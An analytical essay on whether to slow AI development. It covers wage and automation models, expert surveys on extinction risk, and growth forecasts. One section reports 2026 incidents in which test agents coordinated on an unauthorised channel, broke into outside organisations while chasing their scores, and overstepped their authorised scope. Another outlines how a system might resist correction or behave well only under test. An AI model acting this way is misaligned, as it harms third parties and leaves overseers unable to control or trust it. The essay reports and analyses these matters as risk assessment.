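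Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that ownership does not protect people when an economy changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its very strong starting position. But few aristocrats went hungry, so the example supports a fear of relative disempowerment much better than a fear of extinction. Kulveit and colleagues give no probability for either. They quote the AI researcher Critch, who said in 2024 that he personally believed there was a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually hand over control in a way that leads to extinction, mostly between 2030 and 2040.

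Safety tests on individual AI systems would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every system worked as its makers intended. A ban on systems that match people across most tasks, like the one Sanders and Casar propose, would address it more directly by keeping human work necessary. Countries with a ban would still face competition from countries without one.

### Wages when machines can do every task

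In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study how pay changes as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by the computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do increasingly complex tasks over time. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another.

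With the values that Korinek and Suh choose for their simulations, and as long as labour is scarce, the economy's output is

*Y* = 0.5 / (*Φ*² / *K* + (1 − *Φ*)² / *L*),

where *Φ* is the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the stock of machines and other capital, and *L* the amount of labour. At the start *Φ* is 0.608, *K* is 4.6 and *L* is 1. Output is then 2.14, and workers receive 66 percent of it, or 1.40. Once machines can do everything, a worker and a unit of capital are interchangeable. Output becomes 0.5 × (*K* + *L*), so the wage is 0.5, which is 64 percent less than at the start.

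Wages can rise for some time before they fall. While plenty of tasks still need people, automation makes the economy more productive and labour remains scarce. Wages drop when displaced workers crowd into too few remaining tasks. Investment works against this, because more capital makes the remaining workers scarcer again. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
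|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large burst, then a long tail of hard tasks | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

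The outcome for wages depends most on whether human work has an upper limit of complexity. If it does, machines eventually reach the limit and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If there are always enough harder tasks, wages can keep rising. Nobody knows which is true, although Korinek and Suh note that the human brain has finite computing ability, which is a reason to expect a limit. Scarce materials would also hold down wages. When they add a resource in fixed supply that earns 10 percent of national income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual.

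The speed of automation also matters. In the version without a limit, long-run wage growth depends on *a*, the share of the remaining tasks that firms automate each year. With the same parameter values, wages grow at 2*a* as long as *a* is at most 9 percent. Between 9 and 18 percent they grow at 2 × (18% − *a*), and above 18 percent they collapse. Slowing automation from 15 to 9 percent a year would raise wage growth from 6 to 18 percent, while slowing it from 3 to 1 percent would cut wage growth from 6 to 2 percent. These figures are far too high to be forecasts, but they show that workers benefit from a slowdown only if automation is outpacing investment. Where machines will eventually do everything, Korinek and Suh find that a slowdown could bring workers significant gains, though it would also sacrifice a growing fraction of output. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such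 as judge and priest.

Restrepo (2025) reaches a less gloomy result in *We Won't be Missed*. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council of Anthropic, assumes that AI can eventually do all work and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. In his model, the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker sets a ceiling on that worker's wage. If an hour of bookkeeping takes 20 dollars' worth of computing, no firm will pay a bookkeeper more than 20 dollars an hour. Wages do not fall to zero, because employing a worker frees computing power for other valuable uses. People may keep doing some work that growth does not depend on, such as hospitality or live performance, but it pays less than the ceiling, because otherwise firms would automate it.

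The labour share, however, goes to zero. Once AI does all the work that growth depends on, the labour share cannot exceed

*H* / (*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the economy's total computing power and *H* the computing power needed to replicate all human workers. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers at present. Taking the lower figure for the brain and 8 billion people, *H* is 8 × 10²⁵. If AI needs as much computation as a brain does, total computing power would have to grow about ten-million-fold, to 10²⁸, before the limit on the labour share fell below 1 percent.

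Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they did not, some of them could form a zone without AI, produce as they used to, and earn their old wages there. This is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because Restrepo's workers have no computing power before AGI and produce everything by themselves. Korinek and Suh's workers start with machines, which raise their wage to 1.40. Full automation reduces it to 0.5, exactly what they would earn without any capital. Restrepo's result therefore guarantees workers only what they could earn without capital. He acknowledges that the guarantee fails if production also needs other finite resources, because people in the AI-free zone would have to compete for them with the AI economy, although he expects AI to make resources such as land and energy less scarce.

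Individual workers can lose in either model. Restrepo finds that total wages rise smoothly if computing power is the limiting factor, because firms then automate a task only when they can spare the computing power. If computing power is plentiful and new algorithms are the limiting factor, each new algorithm can suddenly cut the pay of people whose work it automates. Restrepo doesn't say so, but this suggests an economic argument for limiting data centres, since automation would be more gradual with less computing power.

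Good wages would not guarantee that people keep control. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but that after AGI "we would not be missed". Workers in his model could be well paid and still gain no leverage by striking, which worries Kulveit and colleagues.

### Taxing automation for workers' sake

Some economists want to slow automation for reasons unrelated to human survival. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) review three such proposals. In "Inefficient Automation", Beraja and Zorzi argue that employers ignore the hardship of displaced workers who cannot borrow enough to live on while they look for new work, and so automate too much. Costinot and Werning justify a tax on robots by its effect on inequality. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles justify one by the difficulty of the transition, and find that the best tax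 falls to zero over time, as displaced workers retire and young people choose occupations knowing what machines can do.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give another reason why firms may automate more than is good for them. A firm that replaces its staff with AI also leaves its rivals' customers with less money to spend. Suppose that seven firms each pay a worker 100 for a task that AI can do for 30. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on what these firms sell. Each automated task then costs the seven firms 35 in sales, which is half of the 70 in lost pay. The firm that automates saves 70 and loses only a seventh of those sales, or 5, while its six rivals lose the other 30.

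Each further task also costs more to hand over to AI. Suppose this cost rises steadily from 0 for the first task to 100 for the last. A firm then automates 65 percent of its tasks, because the next one costs 65 to hand over and brings in 70 − 5 = 65. The seven firms together would earn the most if each stopped at 35 percent, where the next task costs 35 and brings the group 70 − 35 = 35. No firm gains by holding back alone, since its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales whatever it does. An agreement to hold back would not last either, because each firm could profit by breaking it.

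A tax of 30 on each automated task would make every firm pay for the sales its rivals lose, and would bring automation down to 35 percent. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would not reduce automation, because neither changes whether automating one more task is profitable. The tax could fall over time if the government spent the revenue on retraining. The best tax would be about 17 if displaced workers recovered 60 percent of their pay, and zero if they recovered all of it. If they moved to better-paid jobs, the best policy would be to subsidise automation.

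A tax of 30 percent of the wage is large. The same example supports a complete ban if the government gives enough weight to workers' income. With a weight of one third on workers' income and two thirds on profits, the best level of automation is zero. But the model measures workers' income in money, not in what the money buys. In the basic version, AI produces no more than the workers it replaces, and consumers' gains from lower prices are not counted. These simplifications make automation look worse than it is.

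The model may also exaggerate the loss of sales. It covers a single industry, and in the basic version the owners buy nothing from it. If owners spent half their profits on the industry's products, firms would still automate 61 percent of their tasks, and the excess automation would vanish only as owners came close to spending all their profits there. That is unrealistic for one industry but less so for a whole economy, where profits that owners don't consume can pay for investment, which also creates demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, however, expect layoffs in several industries to reinforce each other. As a test, they suggest looking for profits that fall while firms lay off staff on a large scale. They concede that layoffs have not yet reached that scale, and they don't claim that the economic weakness they describe has already caused a crisis.

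On the whole, these models support slowing automation for a time, but not a general halt. The harm comes from displacement, so it fades as people find new work or retire. A well-chosen tax would still allow any automation whose gains exceed its losses. If only one country introduced the tax, its firms might move the automated work abroad, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend international coordination or charges at the border. Because everyone in these models survives whatever firms do, the results can't show how much growth to give up for a lower risk of extinction.

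The expectation that the tax can be temporary assumes that other jobs exist. In Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's model, young workers can choose an occupation that machines have not taken. If AI ends up doing every task, no such occupation exists, displaced workers never recover their pay, and the reason for the tax remains. By then, though, giving people a share of AI profits would probably help them more than preserving jobs that machines do better.

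### Employment data from 2026

Some firms already say AI is replacing their staff. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. More than 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2025, and in over half the cases employers named AI as a main reason. Such statements are weak evidence, because a company that has hired too many people or is losing sales may prefer to blame AI.

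In August 2026 the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated "Canaries in the Coal Mine", their study of employment records for early signs of displacement among young workers. They estimated that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. They do not claim that AI is reducing employment in general, and the title of the update begins "No Widespread Displacement".

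This kind of gap compares groups and does not measure how many people lost a job. The gap would also be about 19 percent if employment in the exposed jobs had stayed at 100 while employment in the comparison group grew from 100 to 123. Employers can also create such a gap without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer beginners, though this would still hurt the young people who cannot find a first job.

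Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, gives a plausible reason why AI would affect beginners first. Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama and had been a junior member of its staff under President Clinton. He thinks AI could do 95 percent of his junior job, which consisted mostly of short analyses, memos and drafts of speeches, and that about ten people with AI could now do most of what his staff of 35 did. The chair's job is safer because it consists mostly of meetings, testimony and briefings. He thinks whether a worker is replaceable depends on the mix of tasks in the job, and that seniority matters only when it changes that mix. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, another group of White House advisers, spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions, and he considers most of them safer than some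 senior economists at the Council of Economic Advisers.

These are one man's judgements about one unusual office, and the reaction to them was mostly negative, including from former colleagues. But they point to a difficulty in the employment studies. The two White House offices hire similar people, so a measure of exposure based on job titles might treat them alike even though AI threatens one much more than the other.

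Other research makes it less certain that AI caused the Stanford gap. Wu studied recent graduates and found no effect. Both results could be right, since graduates who can't get programming jobs may find other work, which would leave a gap in programming but none among graduates as a whole. Remote work could also explain the gap, because many of the jobs that AI can help with can be done from home. If firms hire fewer beginners because they are hard to train at a distance, employment of young people in these jobs would fall even without AI. Studying jobs that people can do from home but AI does badly would help separate the two causes.

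Even a large effect clearly caused by AI would be poor evidence about human survival. A 19 percent gap for one age group fits a temporary burst of automation as well as the start of a general wage collapse. Good figures would not be very reassuring either, because wages rise before they collapse in Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario. Kulveit and colleagues suggest other measures, such as AI's share of national income (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. These could reveal a gradual loss of control long before it was complete, but they would give no warning of an AI system that suddenly turned against people.

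## Surveys and incidents that bear on the danger from AI

An AI system could turn against people without anyone intending it, because developers do not write a goal into the software. They adjust billions of numbers inside it until its output scores well on training tasks, and a system can score well for more than one reason. A customer-service agent trained on ratings may learn to solve customers' problems or only to make customers feel that their problems are solved, and its makers can't tell which from the ratings alone.

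The next step in the argument is that a system is less likely to reach its goal, whatever the goal is, if somebody switches it off or retrains it. A system that can plan ahead might therefore resist correction for the sake of almost any goal, without malice towards people. It might also behave well during tests to avoid being retrained. If it were better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning, they might be unable to stop it, and they could die because it took resources they needed or removed them as an obstacle.

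Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the bleakest account of the danger in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, they claim that nothing limits AI to human-level ability, that goals set in training will not last once a system can rewrite itself, and that engineers cannot inspect the plans of a network they have grown rather than designed. Others who share the worry are less certain. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

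Any of these steps could fail. Systems may not have lasting goals, or developers may learn to detect bad ones. A hostile system would also have to act in the physical world. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a second doctorate in microbiology, says that an attempt to make a biological weapon would probably fail because so many practical details have to be right. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies that a system could trick people into doing the practical work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that such scenarios are unscientific because nobody can prove or disprove them. Although nobody can test the whole claim about extinction, researchers can test some of its steps, such as whether systems ignore limits that their makers set.

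### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10 percent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

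The most quoted question was how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of respondents answered 1 percent or less and a quarter answered 25 percent or more. The mean is higher than the median because some people gave very high figures. The median describes a typical researcher, but a government that gave every researcher's opinion equal weight would arrive at the mean. Both figures cover disempowerment as well as extinction, so someone who expects gradual disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control step by step, could also give a high answer.

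Small changes in wording move the results. In the previous round, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and put the question in three ways:

| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
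| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but describing a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. The answers about timing have the same problem. In the latest round, the researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of being able to automate every *occupation* only by 2098.

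The doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024, from 5 to 10 percent, overstates the change in opinion. People like round numbers, so a modest change in opinion can move the median straight from one to the other. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the wording, and in 2024 the share was 51 percent with all wordings combined. An older survey fits a slow rise in concern, although it asked a slightly different question. The median respondent in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports answers from 2019, gave a 2 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad", with extinction as the example.

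Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the framing of the extinction question in the 2023 round. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's robustness. The question probably puts extinction into the minds of people who rarely think about it. Portfolio reports that when another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3 percent named existential risk. But a researcher can believe in a 10 percent chance of disaster and still worry more about other things from day to day.

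The results also depend on who answers. Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part, and those who were already worried may have been keener to respond. On the other hand, the group thinks it reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event about AI risk at Harvard University gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to an adapted version of the question before the event began.

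*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. They may give low estimates of the risk because they have never considered it properly. But people who find the danger implausible are also unlikely to spend years studying it, so AI safety specialists are partly a self-selected group of people who found the arguments convincing. Their greater knowledge of the arguments therefore does not settle which group to believe.

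Asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent of the researchers chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. Support for a "much slower" pace grew from 5 to 9 percent.

### What forecasters answer

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert gave a 3 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The two groups debated for months and barely narrowed the gap.

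The institute asked a newer panel in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. This is a much wider category than extinction. The table combines the figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* with the overall medians in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article:

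| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast for a catastrophe of this size by 2100 was 12 percent among experts and about 2 percent among superforecasters. The experts' median has since moved much closer to the superforecasters', but this probably has more to do with a change in who was surveyed, since many of the 2022 experts specialised in existential risk. Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting events a few months or years ahead, which hardly qualifies them to judge an unprecedented event at the end of the century. AI experts have no record of predicting such events either.

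The gap between the last two rows is the closest any survey comes to estimating what a slowdown could achieve. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought faster progress more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. But the gap does not measure the effect of a law. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Progress might be slow because the technology has stalled, which would lower the danger in a way that a law on American companies could not. A law might also only postpone the rapid scenario.

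If forecasters gave low estimates because they expected a slowdown, their estimates are not an argument against one. A commenter on Hanania's essay made this point, and the panel's other answers give it some support. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some panellists thought smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a tenth of humanity died. Such disasters seem likely enough, since the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

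### From a percentage to a yearly hazard

The highest figures come from people inside the industry. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects other estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

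A percentage without a period cannot be compared with anything, so it helps to convert these figures into a yearly hazard. If the total chance over *n* years is *P*, and the danger is the same every year, the hazard is

*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*).

A 5 percent chance over 20 years gives 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26 percent a year. The same formula gives these results for the estimates above:

| Estimate | Total chance | Period | Yearly hazard |
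|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, extinction without regulation or slowdown | 70% | 3 years | 33% |
| Hubinger, extinction | over 10% | 10 years | over 1% |
| Median expert, 10% of people killed, rapid progress | 10% | to 2100 | 0.14% |
| Median expert, 10% of people killed | 5% | to 2100 | 0.07% |
| Median superforecaster, 10% of people killed | 2.4% | to 2100 | 0.03% |

The highest hazard is about a thousand times the lowest, and the true gap is wider because the last three rows include catastrophes that most people would survive. The formula also spreads the danger evenly over time, whereas Hubinger and Williams expect most of it soon. The table omits Irving's 50 percent and the AI Impacts median of 10 percent, which has no deadline. If the researchers AI Impacts surveyed meant the next 20 years, their median implies a hazard of 0.5 percent a year, or 0.14 percent if they meant the rest of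 the century.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that no data support percentages like Hubinger's and that they make a wild claim seem authoritative. But she misstates his deadline as 2030, when he said "within the next decade". Applying the same percentage to the shorter period would more than double the yearly risk, to about 2.4 percent.

Shendruk is right that these are opinions, not measurements. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned, but there is no record of similar species that built superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance within a decade was not unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". The same objection applies to estimates near zero. It is also not reassuring that nothing of the kind has happened yet,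 because at a risk of 1 percent a year, four years in a row would pass safely 96 percent of the time.

### The break-ins of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Insider.gr reports that the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the break-in. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

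METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour. Its August report describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. This resembles the first part of the argument for loss of control, in which a system pursues its score by means its makers did not want.

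Other companies then disclosed similar cases. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency). People made the setup errors, but a system is unsafe if it stays within its authority only when every test is set up correctly.

These cases make parts of the argument that humans could lose control of AI harder to dismiss as speculation. AI systems have acted outside their authorised scope against real targets, and hundreds have done so together. OpenAI took a week to trace the attack to its own agents. The harm occurred during a test, before any customer had used the system for that purpose.

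We can't calculate a frequency for extinction from these incidents. Even for break-ins, we would need to know how many comparable tests ran without one. For break-ins to lead to extinction, systems would have to keep working against people after being discovered and withstand all attempts to stop them. That did not happen in July. Hugging Face noticed the attack, and OpenAI contained its agents and published an account that others can learn from.

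How much such an incident should change someone's estimate of the danger depends on how likely they think it would have been without that danger. Suppose someone gives a 5 percent chance that people will lose control of AI, or odds of 1 to 19. If she thinks the July attack was twice as likely in a world where that happens as in one where it doesn't, her odds become 2 to 19, or about 9.5 percent. If she thinks careless testing would have led to such a break-in in either world, her estimate should stay at 5 percent.

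Nearly all the survey answers above predate the incidents. One exception is a poll of only 103 researchers that the website Cybernews held in early October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30 percent of them found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. Almost 40 percent wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. Still, close to half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

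### The case that the danger is smaller

AI companies have generally rated the danger from their present systems as low. In a pilot report of October 2025, Anthropic said the risk that Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a later catastrophe through its own misaligned actions was very low, but not completely negligible. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. But in September OpenAI put its new model, Astra, at the highest level of its scale for hacking. The companies are judging their own products, which is a reason for caution, although they know these systems better than anyone else. Low ratings for present systems are also compatible with Hubinger's estimate, which concerns the systems of the next ten years.

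"AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers the best-known alternative to the argument that people could lose control of AI. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. A new method has to be turned into a product, and people then have to reorganise their work around it. This takes decades, and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. In their view, even a very capable system gains power only if people connect it to bank accounts, machines or weapons, which they can refuse to do.

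They also think that badly aligned systems would fail early. A system that took instructions too literally would break rules on small errands, so nobody would trust it with a power grid. For the remaining risks, they rely on familiar safeguards such as monitoring, audits, fail-safes and strict limits on what each system can access.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it, over restricting who can build AI. Stronger defences against hacking or epidemics protect people no matter who the attacker is, and they are worth the money even if superintelligence never comes. Restrictions work only if almost everyone obeys them, and they leave AI in the hands of a few companies, so a single failure or abuse does more damage. On this view, a forced slowdown would give up benefits for little safety, and could reduce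 safety by keeping good tools from the people who defend computer networks.

The July attack partly supports this view, since stricter isolation and narrower access, both ordinary security measures, might well have prevented it. But it also weakens the view, because slow adoption gave no protection against agents that did their damage during a developer's own test. The claim that bad systems fail early on small tasks is also weaker for a system that can recognise a test and behave well until it has more power. Resilience, like the trial and error that made cars safer, works only if people survive the failure.

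Much therefore depends on whether people would have time to respond between the first serious failures and the worst one. They might not in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and thought the first machine to surpass people at all intellectual work would be the last invention they would ever need to make, provided it stayed controllable. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* points to programs that already propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at making further changes, but adds that such results do not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration.

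Experts who take the danger very seriously are also unsure. In a September 2026 paper, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others call an intelligence explosion uncertain. The AI Futures Project sounds more confident, judging by the title of its November forecast (listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026), which has the explosion happening in 2027 "after all". If there is no explosion, Narayanan and Kapoor's approach has decades to work. But governments may have to put any limits in place before an explosion starts, while they still can't tell whether they need them.

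## Forecasts and measurements of the gains

If a government slows AI before it knows how dangerous the technology is, it also gives up gains of unknown size. Forecasts of what AI will add to yearly growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces, range from less than a tenth of a percentage point to 100 percent. The forecasts differ partly because forecasters make different guesses about the technology, but even economists who agree about the technology disagree widely about its effects.

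### From Acemoglu to Musk

The usual low benchmark is a 2024 calculation by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He estimated that within ten years AI would affect tasks making up 4.6 percent of the economy and cut their cost by 14.4 percent on average. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu worked from estimates of what the language models of 2023 could do, so his figure is a poor guide to the value of later models.

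Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, multiply similar numbers with newer inputs. By their reckoning, AI could affect about 14 percent of American work in mid-2026, and people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. They then imagine three versions of the start of 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
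|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of that work for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the preceding year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Without AI, the economy in the model grows at 2 percent. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and they stop at 2030 largely because they leave out advances in robotics. Anthropic's Jack Clark told the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank in October 2026 that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* explains that this figure comes from the paper's extreme scenario and is not a prediction, but it adds that AI would do almost all knowledge work in that scenario,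 whereas in the paper AI does about half.

The productivity gain in the extreme scenario is about twenty times Acemoglu's estimate. AI does 30 percent of the work instead of 4.6 percent, a factor of 6.5, and the gain on each task is roughly three times as large. The two estimates therefore differ more in how much work AI will do than in how much it will improve each task.

People in the industry often forecast faster growth. In December 2025 Elon Musk predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and said triple-digit growth was possible in about five years, according to NDTV Profit's *Triple-Digit US GDP Growth In 5 Years* (2025). The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year* reports that by September 2026 his guess for the following year was 4 percent. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* lists other predictions: 10 to 15 percent from Dario Amodei,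 30 percent or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a yearly doubling of the economy from Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher. It also summarises an essay of the same title (September 2026) in which the economists Moll and Imas call double-digit growth extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years.

Moll and Imas's own baseline is 4 to 5 percent, which is hardly pessimistic. The IMF's July forecast for the United States was 2.3 percent for 2026 and 2.2 percent for 2027, according to Straight Arrow News' *Will AI drive a global boom or a bust?*

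### Bottlenecks and saving

Suppose that developing a product takes 100 days of work, 30 of them at a computer and 70 in laboratories, meetings and factories. If AI does the computer work instantly, the team needs 70 days and can develop 43 percent more products a year. An AI a thousand times better would not help any further. In general, if every product needs all kinds of work in fixed proportions and AI makes a share *s* of the work free, output can rise at most by a factor of

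1 / (1 − *s*).

Automating half of the work doubles output, and automating 90 percent raises it tenfold, so automating the last tasks adds the most. The limit is higher if tasks can partly replace one another. With the degree of substitution that Korinek and colleagues use, it becomes 1 / (1 − *s*)², and free computer work would double output in the example.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such bottlenecks weak links. They find that past automation helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving humans to quickly improving machines, but that the tasks left to humans hold growth down. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that in Jones and Tonetti's model output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become visible after 2100. Jones also worked on the Anthropic scenarios, in which output is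 up to 32 percent higher by 2030. Economists with similar ideas about bottlenecks can therefore make very different forecasts, depending on how quickly they assume AI will take over tasks.

A bottleneck limits the level of output, and growth depends on how fast the economy approaches that limit. If firms automated the 30 days of computer work over twenty years, growth would be about 1.8 percentage points higher during that time. If they did so in two years, it would be about 18 points higher. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give such a burst of automation as one of three reasons to think growth could become ten times as fast. The others are that an AI workforce can expand much faster than a human one, and that a growing workforce finds more new ideas, so doubling all inputs more than doubles output. They examined nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively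 rules out explosive growth. In a related model in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks.

Growth also depends on saving, because AI can do more work only if somebody pays for more chips and power stations. In an ordinary economy each extra machine adds less than the one before, since there are only so many people to work with it. If machines can work by themselves, each new one may add as much as the last, and the economy grows at a rate of

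saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation.

Suppose each dollar of machines produces 29 cents of output a year and machines lose 5 percent of their value a year. An economy that saves 23 percent of its output then grows by 0.23 × 0.29 − 0.05, or 1.7 percent a year. One that saves half grows by 9.5 percent.

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, finds a similar contrast in a fuller model. According to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026), growth reaches 11.7 percent a year when households choose how much to save in their own best interest, but only 2.2 percent when saving stays at 23 percent, with the same technology. Saving rises in the model mainly because automation raises the share of income that goes to owners of capital. Households must consume less at first to save more, so comparing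 GDP figures exaggerates the early benefit, even where such growth is possible.

The results of the Anthropic scenarios also depend on how fast investors can supply capital. In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues find that GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030. The gain falls to 21 percent if they assume that the supply of capital responds slowly, and rises to 43 percent if they assume it is perfectly flexible.

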